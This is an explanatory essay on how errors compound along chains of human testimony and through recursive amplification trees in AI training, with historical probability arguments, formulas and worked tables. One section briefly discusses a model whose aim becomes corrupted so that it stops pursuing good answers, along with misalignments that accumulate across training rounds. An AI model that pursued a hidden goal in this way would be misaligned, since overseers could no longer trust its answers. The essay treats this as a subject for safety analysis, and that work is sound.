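# How errors build up along chains of testimony and through recursive amplification, and how to correct them

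## Chains of testimony, amplification and the errors they carry

A testimony chain is a series of people or systems, each of which gets a claim only from the one before. Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too hard for any one person to answer or judge. A person or model splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and a new model is trained to give the combined answer directly. In both cases, whoever receives the final result relies on work that they did not do and mostly cannot check. If each step occasionally introduces an error, the final result may be far less reliable than any single step, depending on how the steps are combined and whether anything along the way corrects mistakes.

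### A claim passed along

Suppose a woman reads on a pharmacy door that the shop shuts at noon on Saturdays. She tells her brother, he tells a colleague, and the colleague tells a neighbour, who plans her Saturday around it. Each telling is one link in a chain, so three links separate the neighbour from the woman who saw the sign. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses "testimony" for any case of one person telling another something, in or out of court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a chain that carries knowledge must lead back to someone who knows directly, for instance by seeing. The same article holds that hearers usually have no serious way to check a speaker's reliability or sincerity during the exchange.

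People have long known that testimony can lose reliability at each link in a chain. Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, recalls the game of Telephone, in which a dozen players whisper a message down a line and nobody expects it to arrive intact. She also cites the legal rule against hearsay, which exists partly because a jury cannot judge the link between the witness in court and the person who saw the event. In the Islamic tradition, professional memorizers handed down reports of the Prophet's sayings over nearly a millennium, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a report's acceptance as authentic depended on each link in its chain. Links can also be very reliable. Roush suggests that readers trust a museum's photograph of a painting, even though it may pass through an editor, a designer and a printer, because doctoring is easy to detect and a museum's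 reputation is hard to win back.

Jennifer Lackey's *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (1999) argues that a speaker can pass on knowledge of a claim without knowing it. In a well-known case, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a creationist named Stella teaches evolution from biologists' books without believing it. Her pupils seem to learn something true that she does not know herself. Lackey also denies that the first speaker in the chain must know the claim, which remains in dispute. The Stella case is enough for estimating error, because a link's quality depends on whether the right claim comes out of it, even when the link is a computer program that believes nothing.

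The neighbour might also hear about the pharmacy from the postman, who heard about it from the pharmacist. She then has parallel chains, meaning several chains that carry the same claim separately to one hearer, and their agreement ought to reassure her. It should reassure her much less if the postman heard about it from the woman at the door. The woman's misreading of the sign would then be a shared error, a mistake that several copies or witnesses make together, so that their agreement hides it.

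### How amplification and distillation work

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification for question-answering. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where a city would need a decade to learn which was better.

1. A person takes the question and picks a subquestion whose answer would help, such as which design costs less in total.
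2. A copy of the current model answers it. Each use of a person or model to answer one question or subquestion is a call.
3. The person asks a few more subquestions, about usefulness and risks for example, and then writes an answer to the original question in the light of the replies.
4. The model trains on pairs of questions and finished answers until it can produce such answers directly, with no subquestions.
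5. The person starts again, now with the better model as helper.

Steps 1 to 3 are amplification, which makes a stronger answerer out of many calls to a weaker one, usually by splitting a question into subquestions. Step 4 is distillation, which trains one model to give directly the answers that the amplified system gives slowly. At the start, the model answers at random and the person does all the useful work. The model then learns the simplest answers, the person uses them to build slightly harder ones, the model learns those, and so on. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would say.

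Subquestions can have subquestions. For example, a question about total cost can be split into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question requires a search for comparable projects. All the calls made for one top question form its call tree, with each call placed above the calls it consults. The recursion depth is the number of levels of subquestions below the top question. A designer can run a deep tree all at once or build up the same depth over several rounds. Christiano and colleagues use several rounds. Each round splits a question only once, and the deeper levels are present only in what the model learned in earlier rounds.

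Iterated amplification rests on the assumptions that a person can break a task into clear smaller parts and can do the smallest pieces unaided. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates both with the defence of a computer network. A person could divide the task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and could judge without help whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

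The 2018 experiments tested neither assumption on people. They used five toy problems and a hand-written program in place of the human. In one problem, the model saw a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items and had to find where an item lands after many repetitions. To find the position after 20 shuffles, the program asked for the position after 10, and then asked where an item in that position lands after 10 more. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, which is decent evidence that the cycle can be stable under favourable conditions. Elementary questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item, always received the correct answer automatically, so every chain of reasoning rested on a perfectly reliable source. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

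Amplification without the retraining has since become practical. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a language model write code that cuts a long text into pieces and calls a model on each piece. One of their tests requires comparing pairs of entries across a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. With a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, answering the calls, it scored 58 at recursion depth one and 76 at depth three. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction using other models, reports that accuracy fell when depth rose to two, so the effect of depth on accuracy varies. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 records of a larger one working recursively, but this taught it to manage calls better, whereas distillation in the sense used here would have taught it to work without them.

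### What a witness, a call and a training round pass on

A recursive call is in much the same position as the neighbour who hears "noon" but never sees the sign. In the formal scheme of *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a finished call adds its answer, but not its working, to the text of the call above it. Any process that builds on a result without redoing it can carry errors forward, whether or not the question has been split. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that mistakes in subtasks may spread as recursion deepens, but says that a single unbroken line of reasoning of the same length runs the same risk.

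Amplification differs from testimony in what each step does. A witness should pass the claim on unchanged, so anyone who can see both ends of a link can measure its error by comparing what went in with what came out. A call in amplification produces a new answer from several others, so there is no original to compare it with. Its errors also combine less simply. A cost estimate that is somewhat off may still leave the better transit design ranked first, while four correct subanswers can yield a bad verdict if the caller weighs them badly. Roush notes that, in reasoning generally, the chance that a conclusion is right differs from the chance that every step towards it was right, since a conclusion can have support that survives a faulty step.

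A caller does have one advantage over a link in a chain, because it holds several answers and can notice when they conflict. The program in the 2018 experiments returned a question mark whenever the replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. The colleague in the pharmacy story has only the brother's word.

Each training round copies a whole pattern of behaviour. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the amplified system in imitative amplification as a human answering with access to a model, which is repeatedly trained to imitate that system. Accuracy can be lost at two points in each round. In the shuffle task, the trained model was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was also slightly less accurate on questions at a given depth than the model was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct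 subanswers to get one answer right.

Training also spreads mistakes across chains. If the brother mishears, only one chain suffers, but a bad habit the model learns in training affects every later call. In the 2018 experiments, people needed to demonstrate only 6,000 to 24,000 splits per task, whereas learning the task from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. A flaw in a few thousand of these demonstrations can therefore shape a very large number of answers.

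### Three kinds of error

Suppose the brother hears "nine" instead of "noon". If his sister repeats it, he will probably hear it correctly. His mistake is a random slip, and a model that samples its answers with some randomness makes similar slips. Repetition exposes them because the same slip rarely happens twice.

Now suppose the sign on the door is badly laid out and the noon closing applies only to one holiday weekend. Ten passers-by may all give the same wrong answer, because the mistake comes from the question and recurs every time someone asks it. Some questions mislead models in the same way. Christiano and colleagues warn that the training questions must cover every subquestion that will come up during amplification. If a type of subquestion is left out, the model is likely to repeat the same wrong answer to it. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from a French AI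 safety centre, uses the term "security amplification" for making inputs that trigger bad behaviour harder to find. Using four copies of one model offers little protection against such inputs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) likewise warns that combining safety techniques, including iterated amplification, helps only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances.

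Finally, the colleague may own a rival pharmacy. He then has a reason to mislead, so his assurance that he checked the sign himself is worth no more than the rest of what he says about it. A corrupted aim like this undermines every later answer and any attempt to verify it. The same problem arises in amplification when a model comes to pursue something other than a good answer. Its replies become part of the combined answers that the next model trains on. CeSIA lists small misalignments that accumulate over repeated rounds among the method's limitations.

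A single failure is often not enough to tell whether a model made a one-off slip or the prompt reliably causes the error. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, a model at recursion depth two had to find a phrase or number hidden in a long text, and it produced mathematical and physical constants from memory instead of searching. Running the same prompt many times would help distinguish between the two explanations.

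### Error maps and stable levels

An error map gives the error probability of a step's output as a function of the error probability of its inputs. On a graph of output error against input error, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. Error grows with each repetition of the step where the map's curve is above the diagonal, and shrinks where it is below. For example, a step that doubles its input error turns 1% into 2%, then 4%, then 8%.

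Suppose a step removes half of the incoming error and adds one percentage point of its own. If the error starts at 10%, it falls to 6%, 4%, 3% and then 2.5%, approaching 2%. If it starts at zero, it rises to 1% and then 1.5%, also approaching 2%. This makes 2% the step's stable error level, the error probability to which repeated use of the error map returns after small disturbances. A process with a low stable level can run for a very long time without getting worse, even though every step is fallible.

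Designers can reduce accumulated error by adding a restoring step, which does no new work and only brings the error back down. The standard example is a majority vote among several answers. An art buyer does something similar when she has her own expert inspect a painting that has passed through many handlers. Reliability amplification, Paul Christiano's name for combining several mostly reliable agents into a more reliable one, is meant to serve the same purpose when answers are too open-ended for counting votes. But voters and experts also make mistakes, so there may be an error threshold, an error rate per component above which no amount of a given kind of redundancy helps.

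A single error rate per step describes random slips well but other kinds of error poorly. An average of 1% may include a few questions that fail every time, and a corrupted aim changes how every later round works.

### A running example

Suppose a question is split into four subquestions, each of which is split into four more, and so on for five rounds of splitting. With one call per question, the tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 calls. The 1,024 calls at the bottom answer directly, and every other call uses the answers from the calls below it. Suppose also that each call goes wrong 1% of the time even when everything it receives from below is correct. The reliability of the top answer then depends on how often a wrong subanswer makes the call above it go wrong, and on whether the calls fail independently or together.

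## Working out how much a chain of witnesses loses

The loss along a chain of witnesses is easier to calculate than the loss in a tree of calls, because each witness has only one source. In 1699 the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* printed an unsigned paper that calculated this loss using the arithmetic of loans. Scholars have since attributed the paper to George Hooper, Bishop of Bath and Wells.

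### Certainty that shrinks like money

In *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, Hooper measured trust in a report by what a hearer would pay to insure against its being wrong. Suppose a messenger brings word of a £1,200 windfall, and the hearer would pay up to £200, a sixth of the sum, for that insurance. The news is then worth £1,000 to him, or five sixths of what it would be worth if it were certain. If the messenger heard it from someone equally trustworthy, it is worth only five sixths of that £1,000, about £833. Each additional messenger who is equally trustworthy reduces the remaining value by another sixth.

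A lender discounts future payments in the same way. At 6% interest, £100 due in a year is worth 100/106 of its face value today, and £100 due in twelve years is worth about half. So if each witness in a chain passes on 100/106 of the certainty, it falls to half at the 12th witness. If each passes on 100/101, it falls to half at about the 70th, and at 1000/1001, at about the 695th.

Hooper used these figures to compare speech with writing. An oral tradition that is passed on every twenty years, and loses about an eighteenth of its credit each time, has lost half its credit after 240 years. A manuscript might last a century before it needs recopying, and Hooper thought it fair to assume that each copying preserves 100/101 of the credit. On those assumptions, a written tradition takes 7,000 years to lose half. Writing keeps its credit longer because each copying loses less than an oral retelling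 and happens less often.

John Craig published a rival law of decay in the same year. According to Prevost and Lhuilier, in *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797), Craig treated suspicion as a steady force like gravity, so that doubt grows with the square of the time and distance a report has travelled. He calculated that the written history of Jesus would lose all credibility in the year 3150, and that oral tradition alone would have lost it around 800. Prevost and Lhuilier reply convincingly that distance weakens a report only by adding tellers, so Craig counted the same loss twice. If a witness a thousand miles away had a voice loud enough to reach the hearer directly, the distance would not matter. Time does weaken a witness's memory, but this weakening starts afresh with each new teller, so one continuous curve cannot describe the whole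 chain.

Pierre-Simon Laplace, like Hooper, calculated the loss from the number of links. In his example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, a report passes through twenty witnesses, each with a probability of 9/10, and the probability of the incident falls below 1/8. Laplace compared this loss to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass. He thought historians had paid too little attention to it, and that many events they regarded as certain would be at least doubtful if they took it into account.

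### An unbroken chain and a true report

Laplace's 1/8 is the probability that all twenty witnesses reported correctly. The last report can still be true if some of them made mistakes. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and each mistake reverses it, a second mistake undoes the first. As Prevost and Lhuilier put it, a witness who lies about a lie restores the truth. If two successive witnesses each reverse 90% of what they hear, the second one's report is right 82% of the time.

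Let *e* be the probability that a link reverses the answer, and let *t* be the probability that the answer reaching that link is true. The answer leaving the link is true if it arrived true and survived, or arrived false and got reversed:

new *t* = (1 − *e*)*t* + *e*(1 − *t*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*t*

Each link therefore multiplies the distance between *t* and one half by (1 − 2*e*). If the first teller has the truth to start with, the probability that the answer is still true after *n* links is

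1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2*e*)^*n*

This is the probability that the last report matches the fact. If yes and no were equally likely before anyone spoke, it is also the probability that a hearer should assign to that report being true.

If a chain has 100 links, each with a 1% error rate, the probability that no link has failed is 0.99^100, or 37%. The probability that the report is true is higher, at 57%, because in another 20% of chains an even number of mistakes cancel out.

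After 100 careful tellers, the report is right 57% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss's 50%. It therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.3. A hearer who had thought the claim 10% likely should raise that to about 13%.

The two calculations also differ in how the error changes along the chain. When witnesses sometimes reverse a yes-or-no report, the error approaches 50%, where the report is no better than a guess. Multiplying the links' reliabilities, as Hooper did, pushes the error towards 100%, because that calculation counts every broken chain as a wrong answer.

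### How many ways there are to be wrong

Most messages have more than one wrong version. Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, imagined an urn of numbered tickets, with a chain of witnesses passing on the number drawn. A witness who gets it wrong is equally likely to name any of the other numbers. A later mistake can still restore the right number by luck, but with many tickets this almost never happens. With *k* tickets, and the same error rate *e* at every link, his formula becomes

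1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) × (1 − *ke*/(*k* − 1))^*n*

With two tickets this is the yes-or-no formula. As the number of tickets grows without limit, it turns into Hooper's plain product. Working it through for 100 links at 1% gives these figures:

| Possible versions | Probability that the last report is true | How much the report multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 48% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 39% | 5.9 |
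| 1,000 | 37% | about 580 |

The probability that the report is true falls as you go down the table, while the strength of the evidence rises. After 100 links, a report that ticket 417 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 is more likely wrong than right, but it still raises the probability of that ticket from 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 3, which is a lot of information. A yes-or-no answer passed through the same 100 people is more likely to be true than the ticket report, but it gives the hearer almost no information.

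The number of possible wrong versions is easy to misjudge. Laplace also considered an urn with a single white ball among many black ones. Suppose there are 999 black balls, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten says that the white one was drawn. The probability that he is right is under 1%, because black balls are drawn far more often and "white" is the only wrong report he can give of one. If each ball instead had its own number and he named number 417, the probability would be 90%, because a mistaken report could have named any of 999 wrong numbers. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) draws a similar distinction. A claim that is improbable only because it is specific, like the winning number in a fair lottery, does not lower the witness's credibility.

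Laplace's formula also assumes that errors spread evenly over the wrong versions, and he warned that they may not if some tickets look like the one drawn. In the pharmacy story, the closing time could be any hour. But if people only ever mishear "noon" as "nine" and "nine" as "noon", the message has only two versions in practice and the yes-or-no formula applies.

For a long story with many details, multiplying the witnesses' reliabilities together is about right. Prevost and Lhuilier tried out a rule under which testimony based on a falsehood can never be true, arguing that later mistakes hardly ever restore a complicated fact once it has been garbled. They thought a judge or historian would be reluctant to rely on mistakes cancelling out, which seems sensible for anything longer than a yes or no.

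A link can also fail by conveying nothing. Prevost and Lhuilier credit the mathematician Johann Lambert with dividing a witness's statements into true, false and insignificant, where insignificant statements are careless remarks about a matter the witness knows little of. One insignificant link makes the rest of the chain insignificant. Suppose each of the 100 links has a 1% chance of failing in this way, and that a teller who has lost the message guesses yes or no. The final answer is then true 68% of the time, against 57% when each failure is a reversal. The error rate per link is therefore not enough to work out how reliable a chain is without also knowing what happens when a link fails.

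### Whether a long chain must lose everything

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), thought that testimony weakens with each step away from the original. He cited the English legal rule that an attested copy of a record is good proof, but a copy of a copy is not, however well attested. His argument assumes that every copying carries some chance of error and that nobody can compare the latest copy with the original, so it fails if the original survives.

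In *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume saw that Locke's argument proves too much. Ancient history reaches modern readers by word of mouth and then through many successive copies, so by Locke's reasoning the evidence for it should already be gone or fading. Yet it seems absurd that future generations, as long as there is printing, should come to doubt that Julius Caesar existed. Hume replied that the links are all of one kind and "depend on the fidelity of Printers and Copyists", so the mind moves along them easily without weighing each one, and its belief stays lively.

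Hume's reply may well be right as psychology, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. A hundred identical links that each lose 1% lose as much in total as a hundred different ones. Hume also assumed that historical evidence starts out as "an entire proof", and he agreed that where the links are only probable, every tradition must eventually lose its force. His reply therefore works only if the links are close to certain.

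There is a better argument close to Hume's. If the links really are alike, measuring the error rate of one gives the rate for all of them, and for printed books that rate can be tiny. Suppose the chance that a new edition of Roman history drops or invents Caesar is one in 100,000. The chance of such an error somewhere in a thousand successive editions is then only about 1%. The error rate for a number in a footnote would be higher. Prevost and Lhuilier thought people might reasonably believe that Caesar beat Pompey as firmly as Caesar's contemporaries did, but they would not fully trust a third- or fourth-hand report of yesterday's noon temperature at the observatory.

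Elizabeth Anscombe went further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She held that certain facts, such as Caesar's assassination, are exempt from doubt within some historical inquiries, and that historians use them to check the chain of records. On this view, belief in those facts doesn't depend on the chain. This assumes that some claims are more secure than any single chain that transmits them, which is plausible for Caesar's assassination but doesn't help with an ordinary rumour.

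Fred Dretske set a stricter standard because he was asking when a hearer gains knowledge. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a wine connoisseur can always recognise a Medoc and knows that Medocs come from Bordeaux, but wrongly believes that Chiantis do too. He pours a Medoc and correctly tells a novice that it is a Bordeaux. Dretske denied that the novice now knows this, since the connoisseur would have said the same about a Chianti. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he applied this reasoning to chains, arguing that a message carries information only if it leaves no chance of error. Under any lower standard, the small chance of error allowed at each link would build up until a long enough chain no longer met the standard.

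His conclusion depends on the premise that knowledge is incompatible with any loss. Someone who only has to decide whether to act on a report can reject that premise and accept 94%. The wine example is still useful because it suggests asking, about any link, whether the teller would have made the claim even if it had been false. The connoisseur's record might be perfect for years if his friends only ever served him Medoc.

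Hume also made a more radical argument about a chain of doubts. *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2020) illustrates it with someone who adds up the first thousand whole numbers by hand and gets 500,500. She may have made a mistake, so the result is only probable. Her estimate of how likely she is to make a mistake may also be wrong, and so may her judgment of how reliable that estimate is. Hume held that each new doubt reduces the original probability until nothing remains of it. The paper's title quotes the philosopher David Stove's verdict on this reasoning.

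Many commentators have read the argument as a long multiplication, and Peijnenburg and Atkinson show where that goes wrong. Let *A* be the claim and *B* the judgement that supports it. The multiplication takes the probability of *A* to be the probability of *B* times the probability of *A* given *B*. But *A* may be true even if *B* is false, so the full formula has a second term:

P(*A*) = P(*A* given *B*) × P(*B*) + P(*A* given not-*B*) × P(not-*B*)

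In their first example, each proposition has a probability of 0.9 if the next one along is true and 0.5 if it is false. If the last proposition is certain, the probability of *A* is 0.9 with one link, 0.86 with two and 0.844 with three, and it approaches 5/6 as the chain gets longer. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, it approaches 3/5, whether the last proposition is certain or only as likely as not. In their 2017 book, they prove that the starting probability stops mattering in this way for all chains except those whose links quickly approach perfect reliability as one goes back.

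The sceptical conclusion depends on assuming that a claim is always false when its support is false. The reply assumes that such a claim is sometimes true anyway, which is more realistic for most claims. But this should give a hearer of testimony little comfort, because the effect of a chain's starting point shrinks as the chain gets longer and disappears in the limit, according to Atkinson and Peijnenburg in *Fading Foundations and the Emergence of Justification*. In the example with 0.9 and 0.5, changing the starting point from certainly true to certainly false changes the probability after ten steps by only about 0.0001. The final probability of 5/6 comes from the two numbers assumed for each step and is practically the same whether or not the first witness saw anything.

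Laplace's urn behaves the same way. As his chain of witnesses grows, the probability that the reported ticket was drawn falls towards 1/*k*, its value before any testimony. Hume's commentators were wrong to think that the probability itself has to reach zero. Locke was closer, because the testimony loses its force, and a claim that was likely to begin with can stay likely even when the testimony has no force left.

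### Ten chains at half certainty

Hooper's remedy for a weak chain of witnesses was to add more chains. If one reporter gives five sixths of certainty, a second who agrees with him supplies five sixths of the missing sixth, and together they give 35/36. By the same rule, ten reporters who each give half certainty together give 1023/1024. Hooper applied this to oral tradition, where a single line of tellers gives only half certainty after 240 years. If ten separate lines deliver the same story at the end of that time, the odds in its favor are better than a thousand to one.

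The calculation depends on what "half" certainty means. Hooper wrote that a tradition at half certainty is "an even Lay", an even bet on whether the story is true. But his rule for combining reporters assumes that the chain carries knowledge of the event half the time and no information either way the other half. The calculation works under that assumption, because ten chains leave the hearer with nothing only if all ten are uninformed, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. A modern calculation of the odds gives almost the same result. If an uninformed chain would have delivered the story whether or not it was true, each agreeing chain doubles the odds, and ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024.

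Now suppose that "half" means as likely false as true, and that the question is a yes-or-no one. Prevost and Lhuilier explain why Hooper's rule then fails. It leaves in combinations where one witness tells the truth and another lies, but witnesses who give the same answer to a yes-or-no question must be all right or all wrong. If each of *r* witnesses is right with probability *p*, the two remaining cases give

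*p*^*r* / (*p*^*r* + (1 − *p*)^*r*)

When *p* is one half, the probability that the story is true is also one half, whether there are ten witnesses or ten thousand. Each witness is no more reliable than a coin toss, so their agreement is no evidence about whether the story is true.

Weak chains are still worth combining if they are slightly better than a coin toss. When ten separate 100-link chains that are each right 57% of the time all agree, they raise even odds to about 14 to 1, a probability of 94%. Applying Hooper's rule to the 37% chance that each chain is unbroken would instead give 99%. The difference matters if a 1% risk of being wrong is acceptable but a 6% risk is not.

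Agreement between witnesses is much stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Laplace worked out the case of two chains whose last witnesses name the same ticket. With 1,000 tickets, and each chain as likely to be wrong as right, their agreement makes it 99.9% certain that they are right, because two chains that erred independently would rarely reach the same wrong number. He added that the probability is much lower if witnesses who mean to deceive could confer. A common source for two honest chains has the same effect.

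Prevost and Lhuilier also asked whether a tradition could become more reliable as it was passed on. They imagined two separate chains of two witnesses each, with one hearer who receives both reports and finds that they agree. They assumed that a falsehood never turns back into truth. If each witness is right about 83% of the time, which they rounded to 5/6, the agreeing reports are exactly as reliable as a single witness. They then treated the group of four as a single witness, built the same pattern out of four such groups, and repeated the process. Starting from witnesses who are right 90% of the time, reliability rises to 95% and then 99%, but starting from 80%, it falls to 76% and then 65%. This is an early example of an error threshold, at about 17% per witness. They stressed that retelling never improves a report. The gain comes from the growing number of separate witnesses, four at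 the first stage and sixteen at the second, and they regarded so regular a tradition as pure fiction.

### Judging a particular chain

American lawyers call it double hearsay when one out-of-court statement quotes another. Whoever wants to use such evidence must show a recognised reason for trusting each statement in the chain, and the jury does not hear any part that lacks one. Suppose a safety agency's report on a workplace accident relies on the employer's accident form, and the form relies on an informal interview with the only eyewitness. A lawyer can defend the report as a public record and the form as a business record, because the people who write such documents normally have good reason to get them right. But if there is no comparable reason to trust the interview, the jury does not hear what the eyewitness supposedly said, even though it appears in both documents.

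The arithmetic supports that rule. When links have different error rates, the yes-or-no formula multiplies their factors of (1 − 2*e*). A link that is as likely to be wrong as right has a factor of zero, so the whole product is zero however good the other links are. But judging each link only as pass or fail misses how small losses build up. Ten links that are each right 95% of the time might all pass, yet a yes-or-no answer relayed through all ten would be right only 67% of the time.

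Someone judging the accident report could go about it like this:

1. **Narrow the question.** The decision may depend only on whether the guard was on the machine. Hooper pointed out that if a story has six equally important particulars, and there is a 5/6 chance that all of them are right, then the chance for any one of them can be as high as 35/36, because a single error would probably fall on one of the other five.
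2. **List the links, starting from whoever saw the event.** Here there are three: eyewitness to interviewer, interviewer to accident form, and form to agency report.
3. **Ask what each link would deliver if it failed.** A clerk who ticks the wrong box reverses the answer. A clerk who leaves the box blank, so that the next person guesses, loses it. An eyewitness who fears for his job may say that the guard was on whether it was or not, and his saying so is then worth nothing.
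4. **Estimate the error rates and combine them.** If they add up to only a few per cent, adding them is good enough: three links at 2% give about 94% under either the product or the yes-or-no formula. Suppose instead that the interview has a 10% chance of reversing the answer and each document has 2%. The factors are 0.8, 0.96 and 0.96, which multiply to 0.74, so the report is right with a probability of 87%. These rates are guesses, and experiments with real chains give a better basis for them.
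5. **Bring in what was likely beforehand.** A probability of 87% amounts to odds of 6.6 to 1. If guards are missing in a quarter of such accidents, and the report says that this one was missing, the probability that it really was is 69%.
6. **Work on the worst link, or go round it.** Perfect paperwork would raise the 87% only to 90%. Halving the error in the interview would raise it to 91%, and calling the eyewitness to testify would remove all three links at once.

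## Working out how failure grows with recursion depth

A chain of five links, each with a 1% chance of failing, has a 95% chance of containing no failure. The running example is also five levels deep, and its calls also go wrong 1% of the time, but it makes 1,365 calls, so the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^1,365, or about one in a million. On average, about 14 calls go wrong. Failures grow faster here because each extra level of splitting multiplies the number of calls by about four, while an extra link in a chain adds only one more person who can make a mistake.

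The work in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle grows in the same way. A player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move ten discs, she moves nine out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the nine back on top of it. Moving nine discs breaks down in the same way, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and ten discs take 1,023. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a solver who gets one move in a thousand wrong would complete all 1,023 correctly only 36% of the time. The best of the small models trained for the paper solved only the one-disc puzzle.

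For the running example to have a 90% chance of containing no mistakes, each call could go wrong at most about once in 13,000 times. With ten levels instead of five, the tree would have 1.4 million calls, and each could go wrong at most about once in 13 million times.

Splitting can still help because small questions are easier than large ones. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) estimates the benefit for questions that require picking one answer from a list. In its theory, the error on a question with *m* options grows as *m*^(2/*d*), where *d* is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. If *d* is 3, picking one of 1,024 answers in a single step has about eight times the predicted error of making five four-way choices in a row. Ten two-way choices have about a quarter more predicted error than the five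 four-way ones, so splitting too finely also reduces accuracy. These figures come from upper bounds on the error, and the main test of the scaling used image classifiers and artificial data. The theory also describes a reasoner who follows one branch and makes five choices, whereas the running example makes every call in the tree.

### Ten decisions and a tree of copies

In 2016 Paul Christiano gave an example of how combining agents can make them less reliable. A weak agent makes a bad decision 1% of the time. A stronger agent combines ten such decisions, and its result is bad if any one of them is bad, which happens about 10% of the time.

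Christiano warned that if amplification is repeated several times, the probability of failure could quickly approach 1, even if it starts out extremely small. On his premises, combining ten of the stronger agent's decisions gives a failure rate of 63%, and combining ten of the resulting decisions gives one above 99.99%. Even an agent that initially fails once in a million times reaches a failure rate of 1% after four rounds and 63% after six.

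His idealised version of such a process is called HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers each subquestion exactly as the same person would if she had the machine too. In effect, she consults copies of herself, who consult further copies, and so on without end. The running example is a finite version of HCH in which each copy asks four questions and the consulting stops after five levels.

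HCH involves no training, so nothing is lost in distillation. Any errors come from the copies' mistakes and how other copies handle them. If each copy makes a mistake 1% of the time and every mistake is fatal, each added level makes HCH more likely to fail, and an endless tree is certain to fail. The case for deep recursion therefore depends on many mistakes being harmless.

### When a wrong subanswer does no harm

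A call can often return the right answer even when one of its subanswers is wrong. Let *s* be the probability that a wrong subanswer makes the call above it wrong when it would otherwise have been right. Let *e* be the probability that a call goes wrong when all its subanswers are right, *b* the number of subanswers per call, and *q* the probability that a given subanswer is wrong.

A given subanswer does harm only if it is wrong and also spoils the call, which has probability *sq*. If the subanswers fail independently, the chance that none of the *b* subanswers does harm is (1 − *sq*)^*b*. The caller must also do its own part correctly, with probability 1 − *e*. The probability that the call gives a wrong answer is therefore

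*q*′ = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *sq*)^*b*

This is the error map for one level of the tree. The calls at the bottom have no subanswers, so their error is just *e*, and applying the map five times gives the error of the top answer. With *b* = 4 and *e* = 1%, the results are:

| *s* | *bs* | Top answer wrong, 5 levels | Top answer wrong, 10 levels | Level at which the error settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
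| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 5.7% | 9.3% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 43% | 91% | 91% |
| 1 | 4 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% |

The product *bs* determines which of these outcomes a deep tree reaches. While errors are rare, the map is close to *q*′ = *e* + *bsq*, so each level multiplies the error from below by *bs* and adds *e*. If *bs* is less than 1, the inherited error shrinks at each level, and the total error settles at or slightly below *e*/(1 − *bs*). If *bs* is greater than 1, the inherited error grows until wrong answers are common.

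Following a single mistake upwards shows why. A mistake at the bottom of the running example has to get past five callers to reach the top. If *s* is 0.2, the chance of that is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000, so all 1,024 bottom calls together add about 0.3 percentage points to the error at the top. If *s* is 0.5, the chance is 1 in 32, and the same calls add about 32 points. Each level down multiplies a mistake's chance of reaching the top by *s*, but it also multiplies the number of calls by four, so deeper levels add less error than shallower ones only if *s* is below a quarter.

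In a chain, *b* is 1, so *bs* cannot exceed 1, however faithfully each link repeats the mistakes it receives. Error therefore grows by at most about *e* per link in a chain, while in a tree it can double or triple at every level.

If *bs* stays above 1, making each call more accurate helps much less in deep trees than in shallow ones. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and a designer cuts *e* from 1% to 0.01%. At five levels, the chance that the top answer is wrong falls from 43% to about 0.6%. But that chance still roughly doubles with each level, so by twelve levels about half the top answers are wrong, and in deeper trees the error still settles at 91%. A better model may be enough for a shallow tree, but for a deep one the designer has to lower *s* or have each call rely on fewer subanswers.

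Perfect answers at the bottom wouldn't reduce the error much in a deep tree either, because the error map has only one stable level for given values of *e*, *b* and *s*, and the error approaches it from any starting point. Under this formula, the benefit of the perfect elementary answers in Christiano's 2018 experiments would fade as the tree got deeper.

### What lets a mistake through

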